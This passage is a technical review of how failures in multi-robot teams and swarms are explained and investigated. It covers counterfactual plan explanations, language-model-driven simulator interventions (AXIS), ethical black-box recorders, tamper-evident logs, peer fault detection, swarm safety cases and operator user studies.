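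An operator who doubts the plan proposes a different allocation, for example by giving a task to the dump truck instead of the ambulance. The planner then recomputes the schedule and the routes. The alternative is infeasible if a robot lacks a capability its task requires, if a task would start before another that must come first, or if no route exists. In that case, CE-MRS gives the reason.

If the alternative is feasible, CE-MRS compares the two plans. It reports every change in the allocation. It also compares the times for the whole mission, each task and each robot, but reports only differences of more than 10%. Schneider and colleagues chose this threshold by simulating many operators' proposals and finding the point beyond which raising it made much less difference. They note that other applications may need a different threshold.

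In one example, the operator asks about a pile of debris that the plan assigns to the ambulance. CE-MRS lists the capabilities of both vehicles and reports that either could do the job. Using the dump truck would lengthen the mission from 45.6 minutes to 63.4. CE-MRS calls this 32% more time, apparently because it divides the difference by the average of the two durations, but the actual increase is 39%. It gives the vehicles' speeds as a possible reason. The ambulance travels at 40 metres a second and the dump truck at 4.

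The ambulance's speed should have been 8 metres a second, but the researchers had deliberately entered the wrong value. The explanation reveals the error because the planner's choice of the ambulance depends on that speed. For the same kind of question, CMAoE shows that the alternative takes 16.7 minutes longer and lists which tasks take more or less time, but it doesn't show the speeds.

### Errors fixed and errors missed

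Schneider and colleagues tested both methods with 22 people, 11 for each. Everyone worked through six simulated emergencies with the same four robots (a dump truck, two fire engines and an ambulance) and seven tasks, such as clearing debris and defusing a bomb. Four of the six specifications contained five errors each. Participants first judged whether the plan was correct. If they suspected errors, they could propose alternatives, read the explanations and correct the specification one value at a time. At the end, they said whether they thought any errors remained.

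| Measure | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Average number of unnecessary corrections | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Faulty specifications that still had an error at the end | 75% | 100% |
| Correct judgement before explanations | 77.3% | 69.7% |
| Correct judgement at the end | 18.2% | 22.7% |

CE-MRS clearly helped people find errors in the robots' capabilities and the tasks' requirements. The two groups fixed speed errors at similar rates, but only 2 of the 20 planted errors were about speed, so this comparison is weak.

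Part of CE-MRS's advantage comes from the choice of CMAoE as the baseline. CMAoE assumes that a plan with the requested property exists, so it returned only an error message when an error in the capabilities or requirements made the proposed allocation impossible to plan. CE-MRS also displayed the capabilities next to the requirements, which might have helped even without a comparison of plans. A third group that saw only this display would have separated the effect of the display from the effect of comparing plans.

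The last two rows of the table are more worrying. Before the explanations, the participants did only slightly better than someone who called every plan faulty, who would have been right 67% of the time. At the end, they were right about whether errors remained in the faulty specifications in about a fifth of cases. Always answering that errors remained would have been right in 75% of cases with CE-MRS and in all cases with CMAoE, so most participants must have accepted plans that were still wrong.

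Schneider and colleagues reply that neither method was designed to show whether a plan is the best one, and that doing so requires other techniques. Operators may also miss errors because of how they use the explanations. Each explanation covers one alternative that the operator thought of, while the specification contains dozens of values. An operator who has found three of five errors may feel that the plan now makes sense, even though none of their questions involved the other two.

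### Why a central plan is an easier case

A central planner already holds a plan of the group's behaviour. It chose this plan by a criterion, such as the shortest total time, so there is a definite answer to why it didn't choose another. The engineer can get the alternative by running the same planner again, and the result is exactly what the planner would have produced.

When behaviour is emergent, no program has compared the outcome with an alternative. None of the four delivery robots at the crossing chose the jam over free movement, and the engineer can't forbid the jam and have a planner work out what the robots would do instead. To get an alternative, the engineer has to intervene on the robots themselves.

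The same difficulty can arise with planned teams once they start work. If a fire engine arrives late because another robot was in its way, comparing two plans won't explain the delay unless the planner's model included the obstruction.

### Choosing among the causes

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the planner with a model that simulates how traffic might develop. Its system, CEMA, explains what one self-driving car did. To explain an action, CEMA cuts the record off shortly before it and simulates many possible futures from that point. Because the model involves chance, the car repeats the action in some futures and not in others.

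CEMA then trains a simple classifier to predict from the other vehicles' behaviour whether the car will act as it did, and reports the features that matter most to the prediction. To find the action's purpose, it compares the car's average rewards in futures with and without the action. In one example, a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it. CEMA explains the lane change by reporting that the other vehicle was slower and braking, and that changing lanes would get the car to its goal sooner.

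This way of choosing causes comes from psychology. According to the counterfactual effect size model, people explain an event by imagining similar situations and picking the factor most strongly correlated with the event across them. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people blame the drinking, because in most similar situations a crash depends much more on whether the driver is drunk than on that particular tree.

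The strength of the association between a possible cause $C$ and an event $E$ is their correlation across the imagined situations:

$$\rho(C,E) = \frac{P(C,E) - P(C)\,P(E)}{\sqrt{P(C)\,(1-P(C))\,P(E)\,(1-P(E))}}.$$

Suppose a car changes lanes exactly when the car ahead brakes and the left lane is free. The car ahead brakes in 10% of the simulated futures and the left lane is free in 90%, independently. The lane change then correlates at 0.94 with the braking and 0.10 with the free lane. Both conditions are necessary, but the model selects the braking as the explanation, as most people would.

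In a traffic jam, the percentages might be reversed. The correlations would then swap too, and the explanation would be that a gap opened on the left, even though the car follows the same rule in both cases. This kind of explanation therefore depends on how common each condition is in the simulator, as well as on how the car decides.

Gyevnar and colleagues report that CEMA identified the causes that experts had named, even with many other vehicles present. People rated its explanations at least as highly as those written by humans. But CEMA relies on variation that arises by chance in the simulated futures. If two features always occur together, such as a vehicle's braking and its brake lights, the classifier can't identify which one matters.

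### A language model that runs its own tests

The successor to CEMA changes one thing at a time on purpose. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, call it AXIS. A large language model chooses the changes, using four commands:

| Command | Effect in the simulator |
|---|---|
| `add` | Adds a vehicle with a given starting point and goal |
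| `remove` | Takes a vehicle out from the start |
| `whatif` | Makes a vehicle carry out a given manoeuvre from a given time |
| `what` | Looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time |

The process works as follows:

1. A user asks why a vehicle acted as it did.
2. A program turns the record of the scene into text, including the vehicles' positions, speeds and manoeuvres.
3. The language model reads the text and chooses a command.
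4. The simulator goes back to the right moment, makes the change, and runs all the vehicles forward from there.
5. The program turns the result into text, including how well the vehicle did on measures such as the time to its goal.
6. The language model writes a provisional explanation and returns to step 3. It can stop whenever it has enough information, and must stop after ten rounds.
7. The language model writes a final explanation based on all the rounds.

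In the paper's example, the user asks why Vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. The language model first removes Vehicle 1, and Vehicle 0 stays in its lane. It then forces Vehicle 0 to stay in its lane with Vehicle 1 present, which makes the drive less safe and less efficient. Finally, it looks up Vehicle 2, which was giving way, and rules it out as an influence. Its explanation is that Vehicle 1 had blocked Vehicle 0's path.

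The two interventions support this explanation well. The conclusion about Vehicle 2 has weaker support, because looking up what a vehicle was doing doesn't show what would have happened without it. Removing Vehicle 2 would have tested that conclusion.

AXIS takes the idea of comparing similar situations from the effect size model, but its language model assesses the results without calculating a correlation. The language models ran about five rounds on average, which covers only a small sample of possible situations.

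### How well the explanations did

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten simulated driving scenes with up to five vehicles. In five scenes, every vehicle drove sensibly. In two, another vehicle behaved irrationally, for example by slowing down as if to turn and then driving straight on. In the other three, the car whose actions AXIS was explaining had to infer the presence of a vehicle it couldn't see.

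Five language models wrote explanations with AXIS and, for comparison, from the initial description alone. A different language model, Claude 3.5, then scored each explanation from 1 to 5 against an expert's description of the scene. It also used each explanation to predict the car's goal and next manoeuvre, with four options for each. Without any explanation, it got 56% of the goals and 53% of the manoeuvres right.

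| Language model | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goals predicted | Manoeuvres predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Correctness rose for all five models, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The scenes came with only 22 questions, so a rise from 59% to 73% means three more correct predictions. No model's gain is large compared with its margin of error. Gyevnár and colleagues also selected the best explanation from all the rounds, partly by its correctness score, and reported that score. The language models working alone had only one attempt.

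An earlier version of the paper, under the same title (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), also lists the average scores over all rounds. In the seven scenes where no vehicle was hidden, AXIS scored lower than the language model alone in 13 of 35 combinations of scene and model. One of the expert descriptions, as printed, has the car moving to the left lane, although in that scene it moved right.

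AXIS identified the right causes when everyone drove sensibly. In the scenes with irrational driving, the language models mostly ignored that driving and never tried forcing a vehicle to behave irrationally. Their input included the possibility of hidden vehicles, but they either missed this cause or treated every other vehicle as hidden. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones might do better. Still, these failures matter for investigating incidents, because incidents often involve a robot doing something nobody expected.

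Gyevnár and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's scores are a preliminary substitute for human ratings and call for a study with people. They found, for instance, that the model gave explanations lower scores for leaving out exact times and distances, which human readers may not want.

### Can the simulator be trusted?

A counterfactual from AXIS describes what would happen in the simulator. It holds for the real vehicles only if the simulator correctly predicts how they would have moved and how the other drivers would have reacted. Gyevnár and colleagues call this the method's main assumption. If recordings are available, they suggest using them to train a model of the agents' movements. Otherwise, planning algorithms can stand in for the agents.

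The severity of the problem depends on who the other agents are. If all the robots in a swarm carry the same trained network, the engineer can run that network in the simulator, so the main sources of error are the simulated physics and sensors. A robotaxi company can do this for its own cars, but it has to guess how human drivers would have reacted. The tests of AXIS don't measure the effect of wrong guesses, because the original scenes were simulated too.

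Gyevnar and colleagues found that CEMA was robust to changes in the accuracy of its traffic model. This is somewhat reassuring, but CEMA and AXIS both explain single manoeuvres over short periods. The questions about AXIS's scenes refer to moments between 4 and 9 seconds after the start, so an error has little time to grow, whereas the robotaxi stall in San Francisco developed over hours.

Feedback makes a simulator's small errors matter more. In the invented example where stopped robotaxis confuse the traffic, the fleet recovers from a backlog of 100 cars but not from one of 110, so a simulator that is off by a tenth could wrongly predict whether the fleet recovers.

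Chance can mislead an investigator even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose 100 robots choose between sites A and B under the two-agree rule. Fifty-one start at A, and eventually all 100 gather there. An engineer wants to know whether they would still have gathered at A if one of the 51 had started at B.

From an even split, the swarm ends up at B in half of all runs. If the engineer's single run is one of these, the robot appears to have decided the outcome. But even with all 51 robots back at A, the swarm ends up at B in 42% of runs. The robot's starting place changed the probability of A from 50% to 58%, and detecting this reliably would take several hundred runs of each version. AXIS runs each change once, which may be enough when a car has an obvious reason to change lanes, but not for a swarm near a tipping point.

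Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS only on questions about one vehicle, and left open how well it would work with many more agents. With the delivery robots at the crossing, it could miss part of the cause. If the user asks why Robot 1 is waiting, the language model may remove Robot 2 and, when Robot 1 then drives off, name Robot 2 as the cause. Removing Robot 3 or Robot 4 would also have freed Robot 1. The language model would have to try all three removals to find the loop, and it may stop after the first one that frees Robot 1.

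AXIS's explanations refer to what the vehicles did and the rewards they received. Gyevnár and colleagues point out that the method isn't suited to explaining how a policy works internally. An engineer with access to the robots' software could add a command that sets an internal variable.

The simulator would then have to restart each robot with the internal state it had at that moment, because position and speed are not enough to restore a robot with memory. If Chaturvedi and colleagues' foragers restarted with their recurrent networks reset, they might move differently from the first step, even if the engineer had changed nothing else.

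## What must be recorded to trace a group failure to its cause?

An engineer can restart a robot in a simulator from the internal state it had during an incident only if the robot recorded that state at the time. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends recording the robot's sensor data, the state of its behaviour program, the controller's variables and the robot's configuration. Engineers can then study a run without the stress of supervising it live.

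After a group failure, the investigator also has to work out how the robots affected one another.

| Record | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Sensor input | Whether a robot failed to detect its neighbour or detected it and drove on |
| Chosen action and actual movement | Whether a robot decided to stop or its motors failed |
| Safety state | Whether a stationary robot was giving way, had a fault or was waiting for help |
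| Messages sent and received | Whether one robot's message led to another's action |
| Model version | Whether the software in the laboratory is the software that was running |
| A clock that can be aligned with the others | Which robot acted first |

The robots' clocks need not agree, as long as the records show how far apart they are. Suppose robot A logs that it stopped at 7.0 seconds and robot B logs that it stopped at 6.3, so B seems to have stopped first. Earlier, A sent a message at 5.0 on its own clock, and B received it at 4.2 on B's clock. B replied at 4.3, and A received the reply at 5.3. A message cannot arrive before it is sent, so B's clock must be between 0.8 and 1.0 seconds behind A's. B therefore stopped between 7.1 and 7.3 seconds on A's clock, after A had stopped.

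*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) contains records of a 96-robot run on a common timeline. They cover 9,834 task attempts and give the time, robot and type for each of 30 faults, which affected 22 robots. A burst of faults in such a list would suggest a shared cause or a fault that spread, but the times and types alone wouldn't show which.

### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed equipping robots with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people.

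The box stores time-stamped sensor readings, each motor's commanded and actual movements, and any text commands. It also stores a code for the robot's decision and, optionally, the reason for it. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so recording can't alter what the robot does. According to the draft, a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own box to answer a user's question.

In one example from the draft, a wheeled robot turns left and gives the reason "obstacle detected". Six of its eight infrared sensors read 0.05 and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15, so an investigator can check the reason against the readings. But at the crossing where four delivery robots wait for one another, "obstacle detected" wouldn't show that the obstacle was another robot or which robot it was.

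The draft has other gaps for anyone investigating a group. It has no dedicated field for messages between robots, although manufacturers can add their own fields. The robot's version number and all the fields for sensors, motors and decisions are optional. By default, the box records motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, and a robot moving at half a metre a second travels a metre in that time.

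Storage is also limited, and new records overwrite the oldest. An aircraft's recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours and a car's as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). If camera images are about 300 kilobytes each, as in the draft's examples, a robot that saves one every ten seconds fills 2 gigabytes in about 18 hours, and one that saves ten a second fills it in 11 minutes. If a stall builds up over hours, as San Francisco's did, robots could overwrite the records of how it began.

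Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) reports that its team has built and tested black boxes for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO. The team has also staged accidents. In one, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident with a wearable robot. Other volunteers interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their testimony with the black box data. There seems to be no published trial in which investigators combined data from the black boxes of several robots after a group failure.

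### Programs with explicit beliefs and goals

The reason field is easiest to fill for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are robots whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan lists the goal it serves and the conditions under which it applies. When the agent adopts a goal, it looks for a plan whose conditions match its current beliefs. A trace of these steps contains the conditions that led the agent to choose the action.

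Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, built a prototype that answers users' questions from such a trace. It constructs a formal explanation, leaves out some of the events, and translates the rest into plain language with a dictionary written for the application.

Developers, designers and users need different amounts of detail. *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) shows how one trace could serve all three. In its example, a household robot brings its owner beer from the fridge, up to a limit of ten a day. The table shows how each group would see the robot's refusal to bring more.

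| Reader | Account of the refusal |
|---|---|
| Developer | In reasoning cycle 11, a request arrived. The agent created the goal `has(owner,beer)`, selected a plan with the condition `too_much(beer)` and sent a message. |
| Designer | The agent had no applicable plan for the goal, so it used its plan for too much beer. |
| User | The robot found that it couldn't meet the request because of the daily limit. |

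The framework builds each account from the more detailed one beneath it. A function $b$ lists the lower-level events behind each event, and a function $\rho$ lists the events that explain it. The two have to fit together:

$$y \in \rho(x),\quad y' \in b(y),\quad x' \in b(x) \;\Rightarrow\; y' \in \rho(x').$$

If event $y$ explains event $x$ in the designer's account, the log events behind $y$ must explain those behind $x$. This prevents a simplified account from including a cause that the detailed one doesn't support. The detailed account can still be wrong, because Yan and colleagues let whoever builds a level define what counts as a cause. Their prototype covers the developer's and designer's levels, and they leave the user's level for future work.

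The example also shows why the detailed account is worth keeping. In the printed code, the robot refuses only if the owner has already had more than ten beers, so it serves an eleventh. An owner refused a twelfth would learn that the daily limit was the reason, which is true but doesn't reveal the mistake. A developer could find the mistake by comparing the rule behind `too_much(beer)` with the number of beers on record.

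If the four delivery robots ran programs of this kind, each trace could contain an entry such as "waiting because Robot 2 is on my right". An investigator who combined the four traces would see that Robot 1 was waiting for Robot 2, Robot 2 for Robot 3, Robot 3 for Robot 4, and Robot 4 for Robot 1. This only works if each belief identifies the other robot and the robots' clocks can be aligned.

### Why a neural policy's log answers less

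A neural policy has no plan conditions to log. The record for one of the simulated prey would contain more than 40 input numbers, the network's activations and a turning rate, but it wouldn't show which numbers mattered. To fill in the black box's reason field, the manufacturer would need a second program to infer a reason or a language model to generate one, and that reason might not be what produced the action.

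The log still lets an engineer repeat the decision and test what it depended on. To repeat it exactly, the engineer needs the full input, the contents of any memory, the random numbers used and the same network weights, so the log must record the model version.

Exact repetition is difficult even with all of this. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that a server handling several requests at once may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Their system runs its replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. If a robot depends on a model hosted by a company that doesn't run requests this way, replays can provide only statistical evidence.

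### Records that people may dispute

After a serious accident, the manufacturer, the operator and the insurer all have reasons to dispute the logs. The draft black box adds a checksum to each record, which reveals accidental damage but not a deliberate change by someone who also recalculates the checksum. In Audita, every agent signs its messages cryptographically and lists the earlier messages it acted on. A recorder then seals the messages in batches so that later changes can be detected.

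Audita then grades each agent's responsibility. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, and looks for the smallest changes to the remaining messages that would have prevented the harm. If this means changing a set of messages $X$ while holding another set $W$ as it was, the grade is

$$\frac{1}{|X| + |W|}.$$

When either of two commands would have caused the accident by itself, both must change to prevent it, so each gets a grade of one half. A command gets a grade of 1 if changing it alone would have prevented the accident. Unlike Shapley values, the grades need not add up to a fixed total. Audita reports a cause only if changing it in a replay lowers the risk of the outcome.

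Existing methods often ask a language model to read the log and identify the agent at fault. According to Du and Chen, the best of these methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases on an established benchmark, and the right step in 14.2%. They report that Audita cut the attribution error to about a third for teams of language models that solve maths problems. It also assigned responsibility correctly in scenarios based on real robot accidents, but Du and Chen built these scenarios and set the correct answers themselves, so independent cases would be a stronger test.

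Audita's main limitation for robot groups is that it can only trace influence that passes through recorded messages. The four robots at the crossing send no messages, because each sees the next one. A signed record of their messages would be empty, and the investigator would have to reconstruct the loop from sensor data.

### Robots that check their neighbours

A robot's own log can also be misleading because the robot may not detect its own faults. *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) describes Winfield and Nembrini's analysis of a swarm that has to surround a beacon. The robots stay together by radio, and a robot turns back when it loses contact with a neighbour and too few of its other neighbours are still in contact with that neighbour. Winfield and Nembrini considered six kinds of failure for each of five behaviours and judged six of the 30 combinations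 serious.

A robot that failed completely never caused a serious problem, because it stopped transmitting and the others carried on without it. But a robot whose motors fail while its radio still works can hold the whole swarm in place, because the others continue to treat it as a member and turn back when they lose contact with it.

Bjerknes confirmed this with ten physical e-pucks, which used infrared light instead of radio. One robot with failed motors often split the swarm. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs. Adding robots may make matters worse, because failures become more frequent and a larger swarm takes longer to get away from a faulty member. If each robot fails once every eight hours on average, a swarm of 10 has a failure every 48 minutes and a swarm of 100 has one about every 5 minutes.

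In Millard's method, robots look for faults in one another. He and colleagues' emergency score also compares predicted and actual states, but there each robot makes the comparison for itself. Millard's robots repeat these steps every five seconds:

1. A robot selects each neighbour that it observed at both the start and the end of the last five seconds.
2. It creates a simulated copy of that neighbour at the starting position, with the internal state that the neighbour broadcast at the time.
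3. It runs the neighbour's controller 30 times with random variation, while the other robots in the simulation repeat their recorded movements.
4. It uses the 30 predicted endpoints $e_i$ to estimate how probable each position is. If $\hat{p}$ is this estimate and $v$ the neighbour's actual endpoint, the robot reports a fault when $\hat{p}(v) < \min_i \hat{p}(e_i)$.

Millard tested this on a simulated swarm of ten robots that stay together, with 100 runs for each fault.

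| Fault | Median share of checks that detected it |
|---|---|
| Both motors dead | 99% |
| One motor at half speed | 99% |
| Robot broadcasts a random internal state | 97% |
| Motors cut out for two seconds at a time | 95% |
| Controller jumps to random states | 93% |
| Robot can't sense any neighbours | 80% |
| Robot can't sense neighbours in front of it | 56% |

The method detects the most harmful fault almost every time. It does worst when a robot can't sense neighbours in front of it, because such a robot moves almost normally. The median stayed at 90% or more with up to six faulty robots out of ten, and in swarms of up to 25.

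One robot moved normally but broadcast a random internal state. Its neighbours flagged it in 97% of checks because their simulations started from the wrong state. An alarm therefore means that a robot's movement doesn't match the state it broadcast, but an investigator still has to find out which is wrong.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Millard found that they were too frequent for the method to be useful when random errors in measured positions reached 5 millimetres. Each robot checked about three neighbours every five seconds, so a swarm of ten made about 360 checks a minute. Even a false alarm rate of 1% would produce three or four false alarms a minute. The swarm tests also used the same simulator for the robots' world and for their predictions, whereas predictions about physical robots would drift from reality.

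Such checks would not detect a deadlock even if they worked perfectly, because each of the four delivery robots does exactly what its controller prescribes and its neighbours predict its behaviour correctly. Detecting the jam requires a check on the group as a whole.

### From a group hazard to evidence of safety

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama and Wilson, 2023) sets out a process for specifying and testing such checks before a swarm goes into service. Its example is a swarm of robots that collect, store and return jackets in a public cloakroom, at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. One hazard is that robots block an important path. The table shows this hazard at each of the six stages.

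| Stage | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Trace how one robot's failure could spread through its neighbours until the swarm blocks a path |
| 2. Safety requirements | Limit the share of robots that may stand still outside the delivery area, and the time each may do so |
| 3. Data | Choose measurements, such as the number of stationary robots, and plan simulations with different faults and surroundings |
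| 4. Behaviour | Write or evolve the rules for individual robots and test the swarm that results |
| 5. Verification | Calculate how long robots are likely to remain stationary, and monitor test runs for any that exceed the limit |
| 6. Deployment | Test the physical swarm in a controlled storage area with a way to shut down every robot, and log expected differences from the earlier tests |

At each stage, the engineers add the results to a safety case, a structured argument that the swarm is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

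The requirements allow at most 10% of the robots to be stationary (not having moved for 10 seconds) outside the delivery area at any time. Every robot outside that area must also move at least once every 100 seconds. Other requirements cover faults. For example, if half the wheel motors fail on half the robots, the number of stationary robots may rise by no more than 10%.

The two basic limits detect different problems. If four robots in a swarm of 50 block one another, only 8% of the swarm is stationary, so the swarm stays within the first limit, but it crosses the second after 100 seconds. Investigators then know which limit the swarm crossed and when, and can check the robots' records from the moments before.

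Another requirement allows no more than five robots to request help from a trained worker at once. This addresses the kind of queue that held up robotaxis during the San Francisco blackout. But the requirement doesn't specify what a sixth robot should do, and if that robot waits, it counts as stationary.

A safety engineer reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and Abeywickrama and Wilson checked all but one in a simulation of a laboratory 4 metres square. This is limited evidence for a venue with thousands of guests. They also left taking one example through the whole process to future work. The case shows how engineers could build an argument for safety, but not yet whether doing so prevents accidents.

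### Standards and laws

Abeywickrama and Wilson found that the international safety standards for industrial and service robots cover individual robots but not hazards that emerge from a swarm. They also listed newer standards and guidance, including IEEE P7001 on transparency, and concluded that none was aimed at swarms.

Hunt and Hauert (2020), in *A checklist for safe robot swarms*, suggest ten questions that engineers should answer before they deploy a swarm, including whether there is a way to analyse its failures. Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025), in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world*, build on these questions. They assess ethical risks for both the individual robots and the swarm using BS 8611, a British standard that gives non-binding guidance. Their four case studies are fictional because they knew of no commercial swarms in use at the time.

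The European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events, comes closest to imposing a legal duty to keep such records. Winfield and colleagues assume that the Act covers robot swarms and will class some as high-risk. A law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), although Du and Chen describe the duty as already in force.

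A duty to record events doesn't ensure that investigators can use the records. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that measures such as audit trails may demonstrate control only on paper. For instance, a company could keep complete logs for every robot in a fleet, but if the logs don't show how the robots' clocks relate, nobody could tell which robot stopped first.

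## Do explanations help the people who supervise robots, and are they true?

An investigator can spend weeks comparing the records of a group failure, but a supervisor whose fleet has just halted needs a short explanation within minutes and has little chance to check it. An explanation may help the supervisor without being true, or the reverse, so its usefulness and its truth need separate evidence.

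### What people ask

Naiseh and colleagues gave their 26 swarm experts one scenario in which the drones suddenly stop and another in which they search the disaster area but miss some of the casualties. For each, the experts suggested explanations and listed the questions they would ask to debug the swarm. The table counts the number of mentions rather than the number of experts.

| Topic | Explanations | Questions | Example of an explanation |
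|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | The robots disagreed about a casualty's features |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | The robots are avoiding obstacles |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | The surroundings limit the connection between robots |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | The casualty is out of sensor range |
| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | There are too few robots to find everyone |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | The swarm had too little training in such surroundings |

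Consensus and communication, which no single robot has by itself, account for 43 of the 100 explanations. Communication and hardware make up 35% of the experts' explanations but only 19% of their questions, so an interface that answers only what people ask could leave out causes they consider likely. The exact ranking matters less because the topics overlap. For example, limited communication appears under both communication and design.

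The experts named three difficulties from their own work:

- Reading an explanation takes time, which could delay an operator's reaction in an emergency.
- More robots produce more information, most of it irrelevant to a given user. In an earlier study that Naiseh and colleagues cite, people preferred a filtered set of explanations to a detailed one from every robot or none at all.
- Information may be missing or out of date when it reaches the operator. One expert would rather withhold an explanation that no longer matches the swarm's state, and another wanted software to measure an explanation's soundness before showing it.

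Developers of path planners ask more specific questions. In *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022) interviewed four experts on warehouses, mines, construction and computer games, and collected questionnaires from ten experts. They sorted the "why" questions into five groups.

| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Plan | Why is there a deadlock between these robots? |
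| Metric | Why is this plan not the best one? |
| Consistency | Why is there always congestion in this area? |
| Algorithm | Why does the planner take so long on this map? |
| Design | Why do I need this many robots? |

Existing methods answered only a few of these questions. They also concentrated on planners that find the best plan, whereas most large real-world systems use faster planners that may not find it. With a faster planner, the true answer to "why this route?" is often a shortcut in the algorithm, and the route may have no advantage.

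Several experts said that congestion often starts with a "core event", such as one robot blocking a path or driving against traffic, and then spreads from robot to robot. They wanted explanations to name this event and the robots most involved, and criticised a prototype explanation that covered only one robot. A core event explains a line of robotaxis behind a disabled car well. But none of the four delivery robots at the crossing started the jam, so a system that always had to name a core event would pick one of them arbitrarily.

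One interviewee doubted that explanations are what people who work next to robots need most urgently, and thought it mattered more that robots move as people expect, so that nobody needs an explanation.

### What operators can take in

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is going on. It has three levels: perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, measured it in 31 people who used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target and avoid hazards. The map showed each robot's basic safety state by colour: dark blue for active, yellow for trapped and light blue for deactivated.

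Twice during each five-minute task, the researchers hid the screen and asked 14 questions, for example about where the robots were and how many would soon be near the target. After the task, participants rated their own awareness. In the second round of tasks, participants who answered more questions correctly tended to bring the robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and distance was −0.61). Self-rated awareness did not correlate significantly with performance.

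Measured and self-rated awareness correlated at −0.51, so people who knew more tended to rate their own awareness lower. Wattearachchi and colleagues state the opposite in their conclusions, so either the sign is a misprint or the conclusion is wrong. They also chose to analyse the second round partly because it contained more significant correlations, which probably makes the relationships look stronger than they are.

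Performance correlated more strongly with perception and projection (about −0.6) than with comprehension (−0.32). The comprehension questions covered things like which region held the most robots, and none were about why the robots had acted as they did, so the weaker correlation doesn't show that causes are unimportant to operators.

The participants generally did well without such explanations. According to a companion paper, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), more than half the robots reached the target in nearly 67% of tasks, and more than half stayed active in nearly 94%. All the participants used the same interface, so the study can't separate the effect of displaying the robots' states from the effect of everything else on the screen.

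Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how changes in the number of robots affect the people watching them. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones in four colours, and reported the colour of the one that vanished. Accuracy hardly depended on whether the swarm had grown or shrunk by two or four drones since the previous clip. After changes of eight or more, people were less accurate if the swarm had grown and more accurate if it had shrunk. Even after small decreases, people tended to rate their workload as high as, or higher than, when the size hadn't changed.

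The task was artificial, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could often flag a missing drone automatically. But the results suggest that operators cope worst when the number of robots needing attention suddenly rises, which is also when they most need an explanation. Summaries such as heatmaps can lower the workload, but operators often still want to inspect individual robots to diagnose faults. Explanations should therefore start with the group and let operators move down to a single robot.

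### Testing whether people predict or repair better

Giving operators more information doesn't ensure that they can use it. In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which information reduces an observer's uncertainty or improves their predictions. Researchers can test this by giving some people an explanation and others only the raw records, then comparing how well each group predicts the robots' next moves or repairs a fault.

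The self-ratings in the tablet study suggest that asking people whether an explanation helped is a poor substitute for measuring whether it did. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025) reports that sharing beliefs about teammates' goals improved how people perceived the collaboration but not how well the team performed. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), people's social impressions of a swarm affected their preferences more strongly than its performance did.

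The user studies of Hasse diagrams and CE-MRS measured what people could do with the explanations. Both found an improvement, although many CE-MRS users still accepted faulty plans.

A false explanation can still help a supervisor predict what the robots will do. For example, someone who wrongly blames warehouse congestion on low batteries may still predict the congestion well. A successful repair is better evidence that an explanation is true than a correct prediction is, but restarting every robot may clear a jam whatever caused it. A true explanation can also fail to help if it is too long to read in time or if the supervisor lacks the background to understand it.

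### Testing whether a substitute behaves like the original

Engineers can also test an explanation without users by turning it into a simple controller and running it in place of the original policy, as researchers did with policy graphs. A related score measures how closely an explanation matches the original policy's decisions. In *xSRL* (2024), which explains single simulated agents, this score was 63.4% for the agent's actions and fell to 42.8% when an attacker disturbed the agent.

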